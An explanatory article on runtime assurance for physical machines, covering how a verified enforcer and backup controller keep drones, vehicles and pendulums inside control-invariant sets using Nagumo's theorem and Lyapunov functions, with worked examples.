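# Safe sets and Lyapunov functions for limiting what an untrusted controller can do

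## Background: plants, equilibria and controllers without guarantees

Runtime assurance is a control engineering technique for safely operating a machine under an unverified controller. A small verified component, the enforcer, sits between the controller and the machine. It passes harmless commands through and changes or replaces any command that would take the machine to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Engineers have applied the idea to fighter aircraft, cars, spacecraft, walking robots and drones. Much of the mathematics is older than these machines and rests largely on the Lyapunov function, a kind of generalised energy. This function decreases as a machine settles towards rest, so the machine does not leave the regions enclosed by the function's level curves.

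The word "control" is used here in its engineering sense. Åström and Murray (2006) note in *Feedback Systems* that its meaning varies between communities, and define it as "the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems". A thermostat and a car's cruise control are controllers in this sense. The term does not refer here to the authority to switch a machine off.

### The control loop

A control loop has four parts. On a drone, the sensors are gyroscopes, accelerometers and perhaps a camera system that tracks position. The controller is a program that turns their readings into commands, and the actuators are the motors and propellers that carry out the commands. The plant is the physical system under control, here the aircraft, together with the equations that describe its motion. The commands move the plant, which changes the next sensor readings. A digital controller repeats this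 loop at a fixed interval, the control period, and the drone keeps moving under the last command until the next one. Feedback of this kind can correct for an unexpected gust of wind, but Åström and Murray warn that it can also cause oscillation or runaway motion if it is badly applied.

The state of the plant, x, is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determine how the plant will move. The input, u, is the list of numbers that the controller chooses. An equation of the form

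x' = f(x, u)

gives the rate of change x' of every entry of the state, for each combination of state and input. For a drone in three dimensions, *Fast RLS Identification Leveraging the Linearized System Sparsity* (2025) uses twelve state variables (three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate) and four inputs, the total thrust and three torques. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane is easier to follow. Its state has six entries: horizontal position p, altitude z, tilt angle θ, and the rates of change of these three. With mass m, moment of inertia J, thrust T and torque M, Newton's laws give

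p'' = −(T/m) sin θ,  z'' = (T/m) cos θ − g,  θ'' = M/J,

where g is the acceleration of gravity and two primes mark an acceleration.

Every actuator has limits, and these matter as much for safety as the equations do. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives figures for a palm-sized drone of 0.033 kg, whose propellers deliver between 0 and 0.60 newtons of thrust. Hovering takes about 0.32 newtons, so the drone, when level, can accelerate upwards at no more than about 8.4 m/s². Beyond a tilt of about 57 degrees, even full thrust cannot support its weight. U denotes the set of permitted inputs.

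The equation x' = f(x, u) is only a model. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a guarantee derived from the model becomes invalid if the real machine deviates from it significantly. A common remedy is to add a disturbance term to the equation for the forces and errors it leaves out, and to assume a bound on the size of that term.

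### Equilibrium, feedback and stability

An equilibrium is a state x* in which the plant stays at rest under a constant input u*:

f(x*, u*) = 0.

A level, motionless drone whose thrust equals its weight satisfies this equation at any position, so a drone has infinitely many equilibria. The form of the constant input depends on which quantities the controller commands. For a 0.75 kg drone with two propellers on one axis, *Dynamic Modeling and LQR Control of a Single Coaxial Drone* (2026) includes the propeller speeds in the input, and their equilibrium value is the speed at which each propeller carries half the weight.

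A feedback law, or control law, is a rule that computes the input from the state:

u = k(x).

Once a control law k is in place, the state obeys x' = f(x, k(x)), so the starting state alone determines the future. Hobbs and colleagues call a law admissible if it produces only inputs in U. Clamping, which replaces each command outside U with the nearest one in U, makes any law admissible, but the clamped law may fail in states where the original would have succeeded.

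An equilibrium is stable under a given law if a plant that starts close to it stays close. Formally, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − x*| < δ implies |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

*Equilibrium points and Lyapunov stability* states explicitly that the definition does not require the plant to return to x*. For example, the rest position of a frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable, even though the pendulum will swing forever after a small push. If the plant also converges to x* over time, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

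A pendulum balanced upright is the harder case. Let θ now be its angle from the vertical, ω the rate of change of that angle, ℓ its length, and u the motor's torque divided by mℓ². Then

θ' = ω,  ω' = (g/ℓ) sin θ + u.

Upright and at rest, with u = 0, the pendulum is in equilibrium. To find out whether that equilibrium is stable, engineers linearise: near x* they replace f by its best linear approximation,

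x' ≈ A(x − x*) + B(u − u*),

where the matrices A and B hold the partial derivatives of f with respect to the state and the input at the equilibrium. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, carries this out for a two-link robot that balances upright. For the simple pendulum it amounts to writing θ in place of sin θ.

The test for stability then concerns the eigenvalues of A, which are the growth rates λ of motions proportional to e^(λt). A linear system without input is asymptotically stable exactly when all of them have negative real part, as FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior* summarises the result. The uncontrolled pendulum has eigenvalues ±√(g/ℓ), one of them positive. At a length of one metre the positive one is about 3.1 per second, so a small lean grows nearly threefold every third of a second. The feedback law u = −k₁θ − k₂ω changes the eigenvalues to the roots of

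λ² + k₂λ + (k₁ − g/ℓ) = 0,

and both roots have negative real part exactly when k₁ > g/ℓ and k₂ > 0. Any such choice of k₁ and k₂ balances the pendulum, provided that it starts close enough to upright.

Linearisation establishes that the controller stabilises the pendulum from some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but the eigenvalues do not give the size of that neighbourhood. Suppose that the motor's maximum torque is half of what gravity exerts on the pendulum when it lies horizontal. A pendulum at rest more than 30 degrees from upright then falls whatever the motor does. The calculation above does not give this 30-degree limit. Lyapunov functions can be used to find a neighbourhood of known size from which the controller works.

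### Safety as a set of allowed states

In everyday speech safety means freedom from harm. In control theory it is a condition on the state. The designer writes down functions φ₁, …, φ_M that must never become negative, and these define the allowed set

{x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}.

A machine is safe if its state never leaves the allowed set, or equivalently, never enters a stated set of bad states. For two aircraft in formation, Hobbs and colleagues define the allowed set with a single function, the distance between the aircraft minus 30 metres. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niz, Andersson and Moreno, considers a drone behind a geo-fence, a virtual boundary around the area where it may fly. The allowed states are the positions inside the fence.

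This definition is deliberately narrow. A drone that never takes off satisfies it. A geo-fence does not protect a person standing inside it unless the drone also has a constraint about people and a way to detect them. Some papers require more than staying inside a set. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), for example, also covers requirements with deadlines, such as reaching a certain condition within a given time. In most methods built on Lyapunov functions, though, staying inside the allowed set is the only safety requirement.

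A plant can also be in the allowed set when leaving it is already unavoidable. If the palm-sized drone is one metre above the floor and falling at 5 m/s, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs about 1.5 metres to stop even at full thrust, so it is certain to crash. An enforcer therefore has to keep the drone inside a smaller set, where some permitted input can always keep it there (a control-invariant set).

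### Why some controllers carry no guarantee

Verifying a controller means establishing that it meets its requirements, preferably before anyone relies on it. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, the evidence must cover every failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so test flights alone cannot supply the evidence, and some of it must come from analysis. An untrusted controller is one that lacks this analysis.

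Neural networks are the best-known controllers without guarantees. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, de Niz (2020) observes that training sets a network's weights, and the resulting computation does not follow application logic that an engineer could check line by line. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) also cites the result that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even if the network in the loop has a single neuron, so no known algorithm is efficient on every instance.

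Tools that check a network in isolation have become quite capable, but proofs about the network and the plant together in a closed loop are harder. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes this to the interaction between the two, which is harder to handle when the plant is nonlinear. Several tools compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the plant could have reached. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, their approximation errors compound, so their guarantees cover only a finite time.

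Neural controllers can still be verified in principle. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to produce a controller together with a certificate of its stability or safety, and how to check the pair formally. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also trains controllers and certificates together, but notes that exact verification is difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. These results suggest that a network trained with a proof in mind is a much more promising candidate for verification than a large network built purely for performance.

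Better tools would not solve the problem of verifying some other controllers, because their programs can change after they are checked. Manufacturers collect data from machines in operation and use it to update the control program, a practice that Maderbacher and colleagues connect with the difficulty of trusting advanced controllers. A proof about the old version does not automatically cover the new one. A network that keeps learning in flight is even harder to verify, since nobody knows at design time what it will compute later. An attacker may also have altered the code, in which case a proof about the original program does not apply to the one that is running.

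The unverified controller can also be a person. In laboratory tests, de Niz, Andersson and Moreno had a user steer a small drone with a game controller, and treated the user's commands as no more predictable than the output of a learning algorithm. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor called on him to recover. An onboard enforcer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this incident because the method works the same way whether the unverified controller is a person or a program.

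### Verifying a small enforcer instead

The alternative is to leave the untrusted controller unverified and prove something about two simpler components, the enforcer and the backup controller. The backup controller is a plain control law that the enforcer can fall back on, such as a command to hover or to brake. Instead of a feedback law u = k(x), the machine runs under a rule that takes the state and the untrusted controller's proposed command and returns a permitted input. That input should stay as close to the proposed command as safety allows. In the Simplex architecture, an early and still common version, the enforcer simply switches from the untrusted controller to the backup. Researchers also call such arrangements safety filters or, in machine learning, shields.

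The proof has to hold for every command that could arrive, so it does not depend on how the untrusted controller works. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it after an update. These advantages matter because, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* estimates, verification methods have trailed new kinds of controller by years to decades.

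Someone still has to verify the backup controller. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on the Simplex architecture take a verified backup and a correct switching rule for granted, although every guarantee depends on them. Hobbs and colleagues regard an enforcer as extra protection and do not accept it as a reason to install a controller that no one has confidence in.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states a guarantee that holds only if the machine starts inside a set that the backup controller can keep it in and the enforcer rejects every command that fails its check. Someone has to find that set before the enforcer has anything to check against. De Niz pictures the behaviour of a suitable plant and controller as a cone with the target state at the bottom, and the Lyapunov function expresses that picture mathematically.

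The enforcer has to decide within one control period whether to override a new command. It has to step in early enough for the backup controller to recover the machine, but not so readily that the untrusted controller rarely operates it.

A safety proof applies to the plant only if its equations describe the plant correctly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics and related systems, lists what a safety filter needs in order to work, beyond correct mathematics: up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the actuators can perform, and a fallback for when the computation fails.

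## Sets of states from which safety can be kept

A vehicle drives straight towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed towards the wall in metres per second. The controller chooses the acceleration u, and the motor and brakes can deliver at most 2 m/s² in either direction:

d' = −v,  v' = u,  −2 ≤ u ≤ 2.

The allowed set is d ≥ 0, so a vehicle that stops with its bumper exactly at the wall still counts as safe.

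Under full braking the speed after t seconds is v − 2t, and the vehicle stops after v/2 seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/4 metres. No other permitted input stops it in a shorter distance, because none reduces the speed faster. An approaching vehicle can therefore stop in time exactly when

d ≥ v²/4.

At 4 m/s, the vehicle needs two seconds and 4 metres to stop. If it is only 3 metres from the wall, it is still in the allowed set, but it will hit the wall at 2 m/s or more whatever the controller does.

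*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle heading towards a wall two metres away at 100 km/h. With the brakes assumed here, it would need about 193 metres to stop. The distance that the region of inevitable collision extends in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the vehicle's speed, and at standstill the region is only the obstacle. *Inevitable Collision States* extends the idea to moving obstacles.

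The balanced pendulum has lost states too, and some of them are exactly upright. Suppose again that the motor's maximum torque is half of what gravity exerts on the pendulum when it lies horizontal, and that the pendulum must not fall to the horizontal. While it swings outwards against full motor torque, the quantity

ω²/2 + (g/ℓ)(cos θ + θ/2)

stays constant, with θ in radians. The motor has to bring the pendulum to rest within the 30-degree limit. Equating the value at upright with the value at rest at 30 degrees gives a limit on the speed. For a pendulum one metre long it is about 1.58 radians, or 91 degrees, per second. A pendulum that passes through upright any faster will fall.

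### Positively invariant and control-invariant sets

A set S is positively invariant under a control law k if every motion of x' = f(x, k(x)) that starts in S stays there:

x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0.

A set S of states is control-invariant if, for every starting state in S, some input signal with values in the allowed set U keeps the state x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for the set inside which a safety filter operates. Control invariance depends only on the plant and its actuators, whereas positive invariance also depends on the particular controller.

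For the vehicle, consider the set

S = {(d, v) : d ≥ 0, and d ≥ v²/4 if v > 0}.

S is control-invariant, because an approaching vehicle can brake to a halt and stay there, and a vehicle that is stationary or moving away can keep its velocity. S is positively invariant under the law that brakes fully whenever v > 0 and otherwise does nothing, but not under the law u = 0, because an approaching vehicle that never brakes reaches the wall from any distance. Any set that is positively invariant under an admissible law is also control-invariant, because the law supplies the required input. We can therefore prove that a set is control-invariant by finding one admissible backup controller that keeps the state in it.

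An enforcer needs a control-invariant set that lies inside the allowed set. Invariance alone does not make a set safe, since the set of all states is invariant under every law but includes the crashes. The allowed set, d ≥ 0, excludes the crashes but is not control-invariant.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds robust versions of both definitions for plants that move in discrete steps. Robust control invariance requires every state in the set to have an input, chosen before the disturbance is known, that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance in a stated range.

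### Nagumo's condition on the boundary

Both definitions concern all future times. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a theorem, in German, that replaces them with a condition on the velocity at each boundary point. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) made his paper available in English after its results had become popular in the design of safety-critical controllers.

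A continuous motion can leave a closed set only through its boundary, so the theorem requires the velocity at each boundary point to be directed into the set or along its edge. These directions form the tangent cone at that point. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) explains that at interior points the cone includes every direction, so only the boundary needs checking.

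If a smooth function h describes the set as S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, the condition for a given law k becomes

∇h(x) · f(x, k(x)) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes along the motion, and h must not decrease on the boundary. Control invariance requires only that at each boundary point some u in U satisfies ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ 0, without fixing a control law. Lavanakul and colleagues state this version for plants in which the input enters linearly, as it does for the vehicle and the pendulum.

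On the curved part of the vehicle's boundary, h = d − v²/4, and its rate of change is

h' = −v − uv/2 = −(v/2)(2 + u).

Full braking, u = −2, makes this zero, and every other permitted input makes it negative. Full braking is therefore the only command that keeps the vehicle safe, and under it the vehicle follows the curve d = v²/4 until it stops at the wall. On the rest of the boundary, where d = 0 and v ≤ 0, h' equals −v, which is never negative.

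One of the theorem's technical requirements is that the motion from each state be unique, and ignoring it can produce a false guarantee. Nagumo's first theorem assumes only that f is continuous, and it guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set. For example, the equation x' = √|x| meets the theorem's condition on the set x ≤ 0, because the velocity at the boundary point is zero. The constant solution x = 0 stays in the set, but x = t²/4 solves the same equation from the same starting point and leaves at once. Nagumo's sixth theorem guarantees that every solution stays if f satisfies a Lipschitz-type bound: between a point outside the set and the nearest point in it, f may differ by at most a fixed multiple of their distance.

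The gradient of h must also be nonzero on the boundary. The function h = −x³ describes the set x ≤ 0, but its gradient at x = 0 is zero, so the inequality holds there even for x' = 1, which leaves the set immediately. Sets with corners, such as a box, have no single gradient at the corners and need the tangent-cone form. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) compares several versions of the theorem that relax the assumptions about smoothness, tangency or uniqueness. The version with inputs also assumes that U is closed and bounded and that the plant equations are bounded and Lipschitz continuous. The vehicle meets these assumptions over any limited range of speeds.

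Motion along the boundary leaves no margin for error. If the brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² instead of 2, a vehicle that starts 4 metres from the wall at 4 m/s hits it at about 0.9 m/s. Nagumo's third theorem requires the velocity at the boundary to point strictly inwards, which is a stronger condition, but it doesn't assume that solutions are unique. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (Livesay, 2025) uses a different kind of tangent cone and is also concerned with robustness to modelling errors.

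### The largest control-invariant set and how to compute it

Each allowed set contains a single largest control-invariant set, which includes every state from which some permitted sequence of inputs keeps the plant in the allowed set forever. This largest set is also commonly called the viability kernel (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2016, *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems*). It exists because the union of control-invariant sets is control-invariant. A state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and the inputs for that set keep the plant in that set. For the vehicle, the largest control-invariant set is the set S above, since every allowed state outside S leads to a collision.

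The intersection of two control-invariant sets may not be control-invariant. Suppose the plant has to leave state A, but can move to either B or C and remain there. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} are both control-invariant, but their intersection contains only A. An engineer who computes one set for a drone's geo-fence and another for its minimum altitude therefore can't assume that a drone in both sets can satisfy both constraints forever.

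The largest set gives the untrusted controller as much freedom as safety permits. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, point out that any law that enforces the constraints must use inputs that keep the state in this set. An enforcer that uses this set therefore blocks only commands that would make a violation unavoidable under the worst-case disturbance.

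The standard way to compute it starts from the whole allowed set X and removes states in rounds. Rungger and Tabuada trace the procedure to Dimitri Bertsekas. Let pre(R) be the set of states from which some permitted input leads into R in one step. Then

R₀ = X,  Rᵢ₊₁ = pre(Rᵢ) ∩ X.

The first round removes states with no successor in X, the second removes states whose successors in X were all removed in the first round, and so on. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) describes the states left after k rounds as those that a control law can keep in X for at least k steps. If a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the largest set from which a control law can keep the system in X indefinitely.

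If the vehicle's controller acts once per second, a state survives k rounds when d ≥ jv − j² for every whole number j from 0 to k, because jv − j² is the distance the vehicle covers in j seconds of full braking. At 10 m/s the required distance is 9 metres after one round, then 16, 21, 24 and finally 25, which is the true stopping distance. Ending the computation after two rounds would leave a set that is too large, because it would still include a vehicle 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, which is certain to collide within three seconds. Rungger and Tabuada stress that the intermediate sets are in general not control-invariant, so no control law derived from them can guarantee safety.

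Sampling adds another error, because the procedure checks the position only at whole seconds. At 5 m/s it gives a minimum distance of 6 metres, although the vehicle needs 6.25. Under full braking from 6 metres, the calculated distance to the wall is zero after two seconds and again after three, but negative in between, so the vehicle hits the wall at 1 m/s. A correct computation also has to check the motion between the steps.

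The procedure may never finish. If the vehicle has a top speed of 10 m/s, it ends after five rounds, but without a top speed no finite number of rounds is enough for all states. The same can happen with linear plants, whose next state is a linear function of the current state and input. Rungger and Tabuada report that finitely many rounds do not in general produce the largest set in one of the most popular settings, a controllable linear plant without disturbances whose constraint sets are polytopes (the counterparts of polygons in any number of dimensions).

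The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. A grid with 100 values per state variable has 10,000 cells for the vehicle, a trillion for the drone that moves in a vertical plane, which has six variables, and 10²⁴ for the full drone, which has twelve. Exact geometric methods avoid the grid, but Rungger and Tabuada warn that the computation they need can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which solve a partial differential equation instead, typically handle fewer than six state variables, according to Wabersich and colleagues. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, recall that engineers abandoned set-based methods for decades because computers were too weak.

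One remedy is to start from a small control-invariant set and enlarge it. For the vehicle, the set of stationary states is control-invariant, since u = 0 keeps the vehicle at rest. The first round adds the states from which the vehicle can stop in one second, which have speeds up to 2 m/s. After five rounds, the set includes speeds up to 10 m/s. Every intermediate set is control-invariant, so the engineer can end the computation after any round and use the result, although ending early leaves out some recoverable states.

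*Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (2018) approximates the largest control-invariant set for a plant with 30 state variables and 15 inputs, but the claim in its title covers only linear plants. Rungger and Tabuada, also working with linear plants, repeatedly shrink an outer set and require each successor state to land inside the previous set by a fixed margin. After finitely many rounds, this produces a set that is control-invariant even under disturbances, though it may be empty if the margin is too large.

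For nonlinear plants with polynomial equations, Korda and colleagues compute sets that are guaranteed to contain the largest set from which safety can be kept. The volumes of these outer sets approach that of the largest set as the degree of the polynomials describing them rises. The researchers acknowledge that the outer sets are not invariant, so an enforcer can't rely on them. The sets can still show that a design can't work, because safety can't be kept from any state outside them.

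### Enforceable states for periodic software

An enforcer is software, and it acts only once per control period P. De Niz, Andersson and Moreno build this into their definition. They write φ for the allowed states and R_P(α, s) for the set of states the plant may be in at the end of the period if it starts in s and the software takes action α. The enforceable states Cφ are a subset of φ such that

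for every s in Cφ there is an action α with R_P(α, s) ⊆ Cφ.

An action that satisfies this inclusion is a safe action in s. The enforcer tests each command against this condition.

This definition is control invariance in discrete time, and it also covers disturbances because R_P can contain several outcomes. The vehicle's set S satisfies the definition. For example, if the vehicle is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, full braking for one period of 0.1 seconds leaves it 3.61 metres from the wall at 3.8 m/s. This state is again on the boundary of S, since 3.8²/4 = 3.61.

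In the geo-fence example, de Niz and colleagues describe the drone by its position and direction of flight, at constant speed. They allow for inertia with a distance δ_B, the furthest the drone can travel towards the fence after the enforcer commands it away. The enforceable states are the positions at least δ_B inside every side of the fence. This is simple to check but only loosely fits the formal definition, which requires the drone to be back in the set by the end of every period. A real drone that reaches the edge of this inner rectangle at speed will drift out of it before turning back, though it will stay inside the fence. To define the set exactly, the state has to include velocity, as it does in the vehicle's condition d ≥ v²/4.

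### Why a smaller set is enough

The enforcer can use any control-invariant subset of the allowed set, even if it is not the largest one. If the plant starts in that subset and the enforcer always chooses an input that keeps it there, the plant stays safe. An engineer can therefore choose a subset that is easy to describe and compute.

Suppose the designer relies on braking at only 1 m/s². The stopping distance is then v²/2, and the set of states with d ≥ v²/2 for an approaching vehicle is also control-invariant. At 4 m/s, the vehicle now needs 8 metres to stop instead of 4 metres. At 4 metres from the wall, it may travel at only 2.8 m/s, although braking at 2 m/s² could still stop it from 4 m/s. But any braking between 1 and 2 m/s² now keeps it in the set, so brakes that deliver 1.9 m/s² no longer cause a collision.

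The subset must itself be control-invariant, and part of a larger control-invariant set may not be. If a designer adds the requirement d ≥ 1 to S, the new set contains a vehicle 1 metre from the wall and approaching at 1 m/s, which cannot avoid coming closer and leaving the set. The designer has to include the margin in the allowed set before calculating the control-invariant set, which gives d ≥ 1 + v²/4.

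According to Korda and colleagues, a common practice for nonlinear plants is to look for invariant sets among the sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function. These sublevel sets are positively invariant under the control law that makes the function decrease, so using them avoids the round-by-round computation, but they may leave out many states from which the plant could still recover.

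## How a Lyapunov function encloses a safe region around an equilibrium

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state near an equilibrium a number that is lowest at the equilibrium. If the backup controller keeps V decreasing, the plant stays in the region where V is no greater than its starting value. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces the idea with a hanging pendulum with friction. The pendulum's motion has no convenient formula, but its energy changes at the rate −bω², where b is the friction coefficient and ω is the angular velocity. Since this rate is never positive, a pendulum that starts with little energy never swings high.

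For a general plant, let x* be the equilibrium, k the backup law and D a region around x*. A continuously differentiable function V is a Lyapunov function on D if V(x*) = 0 and, at every other state in D,

V(x) > 0 and V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, k(x)) < 0.

The second condition uses only the gradient of V and the plant's equations of motion, so checking it doesn't require solving those equations.

### Why the plant stays in a sublevel set

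For a number c > 0, the sublevel set Ω consists of all states with V(x) ≤ c. Suppose Ω is bounded and lies inside D. If a motion that started in Ω ever left it, V would equal c at the last moment before the exit and exceed c immediately afterwards. But at that last moment the state is in Ω and is not x*, so V' < 0 and V must drop below c. This contradiction proves that Ω is positively invariant under k.

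To apply Nagumo's theorem, let h = c − V, which is non-negative exactly on Ω. At the boundary, h strictly increases along trajectories, so the velocity points inwards with some margin for error. The same V works for every smaller c, so one function gives a family of nested invariant sets.

The plant also converges to x*. If V settled at some level L > 0, the state would remain in the closed, bounded set where L ≤ V ≤ c. On this set V' is at most some negative number −m, so V would reach L within a time (c − L)/m and then fall below it, which is a contradiction. Ω is therefore part of the region of attraction. Both arguments need Ω to be bounded, because on an unbounded sublevel set the state could grow without bound while V kept falling.

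The hanging pendulum's energy does not quite meet the definition, since its rate of change is zero whenever the pendulum pauses at the end of a swing. Tedrake explains that in such cases, by LaSalle's theorem, the state converges to the largest invariant set on which V' = 0. For a hanging pendulum with too little energy to go over the top, this set contains only the rest position, because gravity immediately sets the pendulum moving again at any other turning point.

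### The cone picture

For a plant with two state variables, V is a surface above the plane of states, with its lowest point at the equilibrium. The slice at height c outlines the sublevel set. The surface appears as a cone in de Niz's slides, but for a quadratic V it is a rounded bowl. The backup controller always moves the state downhill on this surface.

The untrusted controller may push the state up the cone, to higher values of the Lyapunov function. The enforcer checks the state only at intervals, so de Niz asks for proof that the state is still in the cone after the controller misbehaves between two checks, and proof that the enforcer's recovery action keeps it there. Other slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2020) describe two slices of the cone. The recoverable set, at height 1, is the outer neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the safety set, a smaller scaled copy, is the inner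 one.

### A Lyapunov function for the balanced pendulum

Gross, Maywald and colleagues point out in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller* that total energy is usually a good candidate for V in an uncontrolled system, but that a controller can add energy. Energy therefore does not work directly for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The engineer has to construct V instead, usually starting from the linearised equations.

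The pendulum's equations become simpler in suitable units. Let torque be measured in multiples of what gravity exerts when the pendulum lies horizontal, and time in multiples of √(ℓ/g), which is about 0.32 seconds for a length of one metre. Then

θ' = ω,  ω' = sin θ + u.

The motor can deliver |u| ≤ 1, twice the torque assumed for the pendulum earlier, and the angle must satisfy |θ| ≤ 0.5, or about 29 degrees. The backup law is u = −2θ − 2ω. With θ in place of sin θ, the controlled pendulum obeys

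θ' = ω,  ω' = −θ − 2ω.

Both eigenvalues of its matrix A are −1, so the linearised loop is stable.

For a linear system with x* = 0, a quadratic function V = xᵀPx is enough. Its rate of change is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so the engineer chooses a positive definite matrix W and solves the Lyapunov equation

AᵀP + PA = −W.

If all eigenvalues of A have negative real part, this equation has exactly one solution P, and P is positive definite. With W = I, the identity matrix, the pendulum gives three linear equations for the three different entries of P:

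−2p₁₂ = −1,  p₁₁ − 2p₁₂ − p₂₂ = 0,  2p₁₂ − 4p₂₂ = −1.

The solution is p₁₁ = 1.5 and p₁₂ = p₂₂ = 0.5, so

V = 1.5θ² + θω + 0.5ω² = θ² + ½(θ + ω)².

V' equals −θ² − ω² along the linearised motion. The sublevel sets of V are tilted ellipses in the plane of angle and speed. A different W gives differently shaped ellipses, and optimisation methods can search for ellipses that fit the plant's limits better.

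### Choosing the level c

A larger c gives the untrusted controller more room. The designer takes the largest c for which the sublevel set

- is bounded,
- satisfies every limit on the state,
- contains only states in which the backup law's command respects the actuator limits, and
- lies where V decreases under the actual equations of motion.

The second form of the pendulum's V shows that if V ≤ c, then θ² ≤ c and (θ + ω)² ≤ 2c. The first bound means that the angle limit of 0.5 allows c up to 0.25. The second means that the backup torque, −2(θ + ω), has size at most √(8c). The torque limit allows c only up to 0.125, so it determines the size of the region.

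In this region the angle never exceeds √0.125, about 0.354 radians or 20 degrees. The pendulum can lean that far only while it is swinging back toward upright. At rest it can lean up to 0.289 radians (16.5 degrees), and when upright it can move at up to 0.5 radians per time unit, which is about 90 degrees per second for a one-metre pendulum.

The last condition in the list requires sin θ rather than θ. The exact rate of change is

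V' = −θ² − ω² − (θ + ω)(θ − sin θ).

The difference θ − sin θ has the same sign as θ, and its size is at most |θ|³/6, which in this region is at most 0.021|θ|. Its product with θ therefore only helps V to fall. Its product with ω can work against that, but contributes at most 0.021|θω|, which is no more than 0.0105(θ² + ω²). Hence

V' ≤ −0.989(θ² + ω²),

and V falls at nearly the full linear rate throughout the region.

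For plants with more variables, the limits take a similar form. On the set xᵀPx ≤ c, a linear quantity aᵀx reaches at most √(c aᵀP⁻¹a), so the limit |aᵀx| ≤ b holds throughout the set if c is at most b²/(aᵀP⁻¹a). *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2018) uses constraints of this kind for a drone with twelve state variables. It limits the drone's position to within 2 metres of the equilibrium in each horizontal direction and 5 metres vertically, and its roll, pitch and yaw to 45 degrees, then computes the largest invariant ellipsoid that fits within these limits.

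The torque condition is stricter than necessary. Gross and colleagues instead look for the largest sublevel set on which V decreases with the torque limit applied. If the pendulum's backup law is clamped to |u| ≤ 1, V still decreases everywhere in the set V ≤ 0.25, and only the angle limit prevents a larger set. Near the edge of that set, however, V may fall at only about 0.2V per time unit, roughly a third of the slowest rate in the smaller set. Choosing c = 0.125 keeps the backup law linear and gives a much better bound on how long it takes to recover the pendulum.

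### Why the guarantee is local

Two errors grow with distance from the equilibrium. The first comes from linearisation. For smooth equations it grows at least as the square of the distance, so its contribution to V' grows at least as the cube, while the decrease that the Lyapunov equation provides grows only as the square. Close to the equilibrium the decrease is always larger, so a quadratic V from a stable linearised loop is a valid Lyapunov function in some neighbourhood. Further out, the error may exceed the decrease.

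Tedrake gives the one-dimensional example x' = −x + x³. Linearising around zero gives x' = −x, which suggests V = ½x². Under the full dynamics, V changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative only for 0 < |x| < 1. A state that starts at x = 0.9 returns to zero, while one that starts at x = 1.1 grows without bound. The Lyapunov function gives the exact region of attraction here, which is unusual.

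The second error is saturation. The torque the linear law specifies grows as the pendulum moves further from equilibrium, but the motor cannot deliver more than its limit. At θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.5, for example, the law specifies a torque of 2 and the motor delivers 1.

For the pendulum, saturation matters far more than the error in the linear model. That model exaggerates the pull of gravity, by 2 per cent at the edge of the region and by 19 per cent at one radian, and a control law that can counteract the exaggerated pull can also counteract the actual one. If the motor had no torque limit, V would decrease at every angle and speed. In simulations by Gross and colleagues of their own pendulum without a torque limit, the controller likewise seemed to succeed from every starting state.

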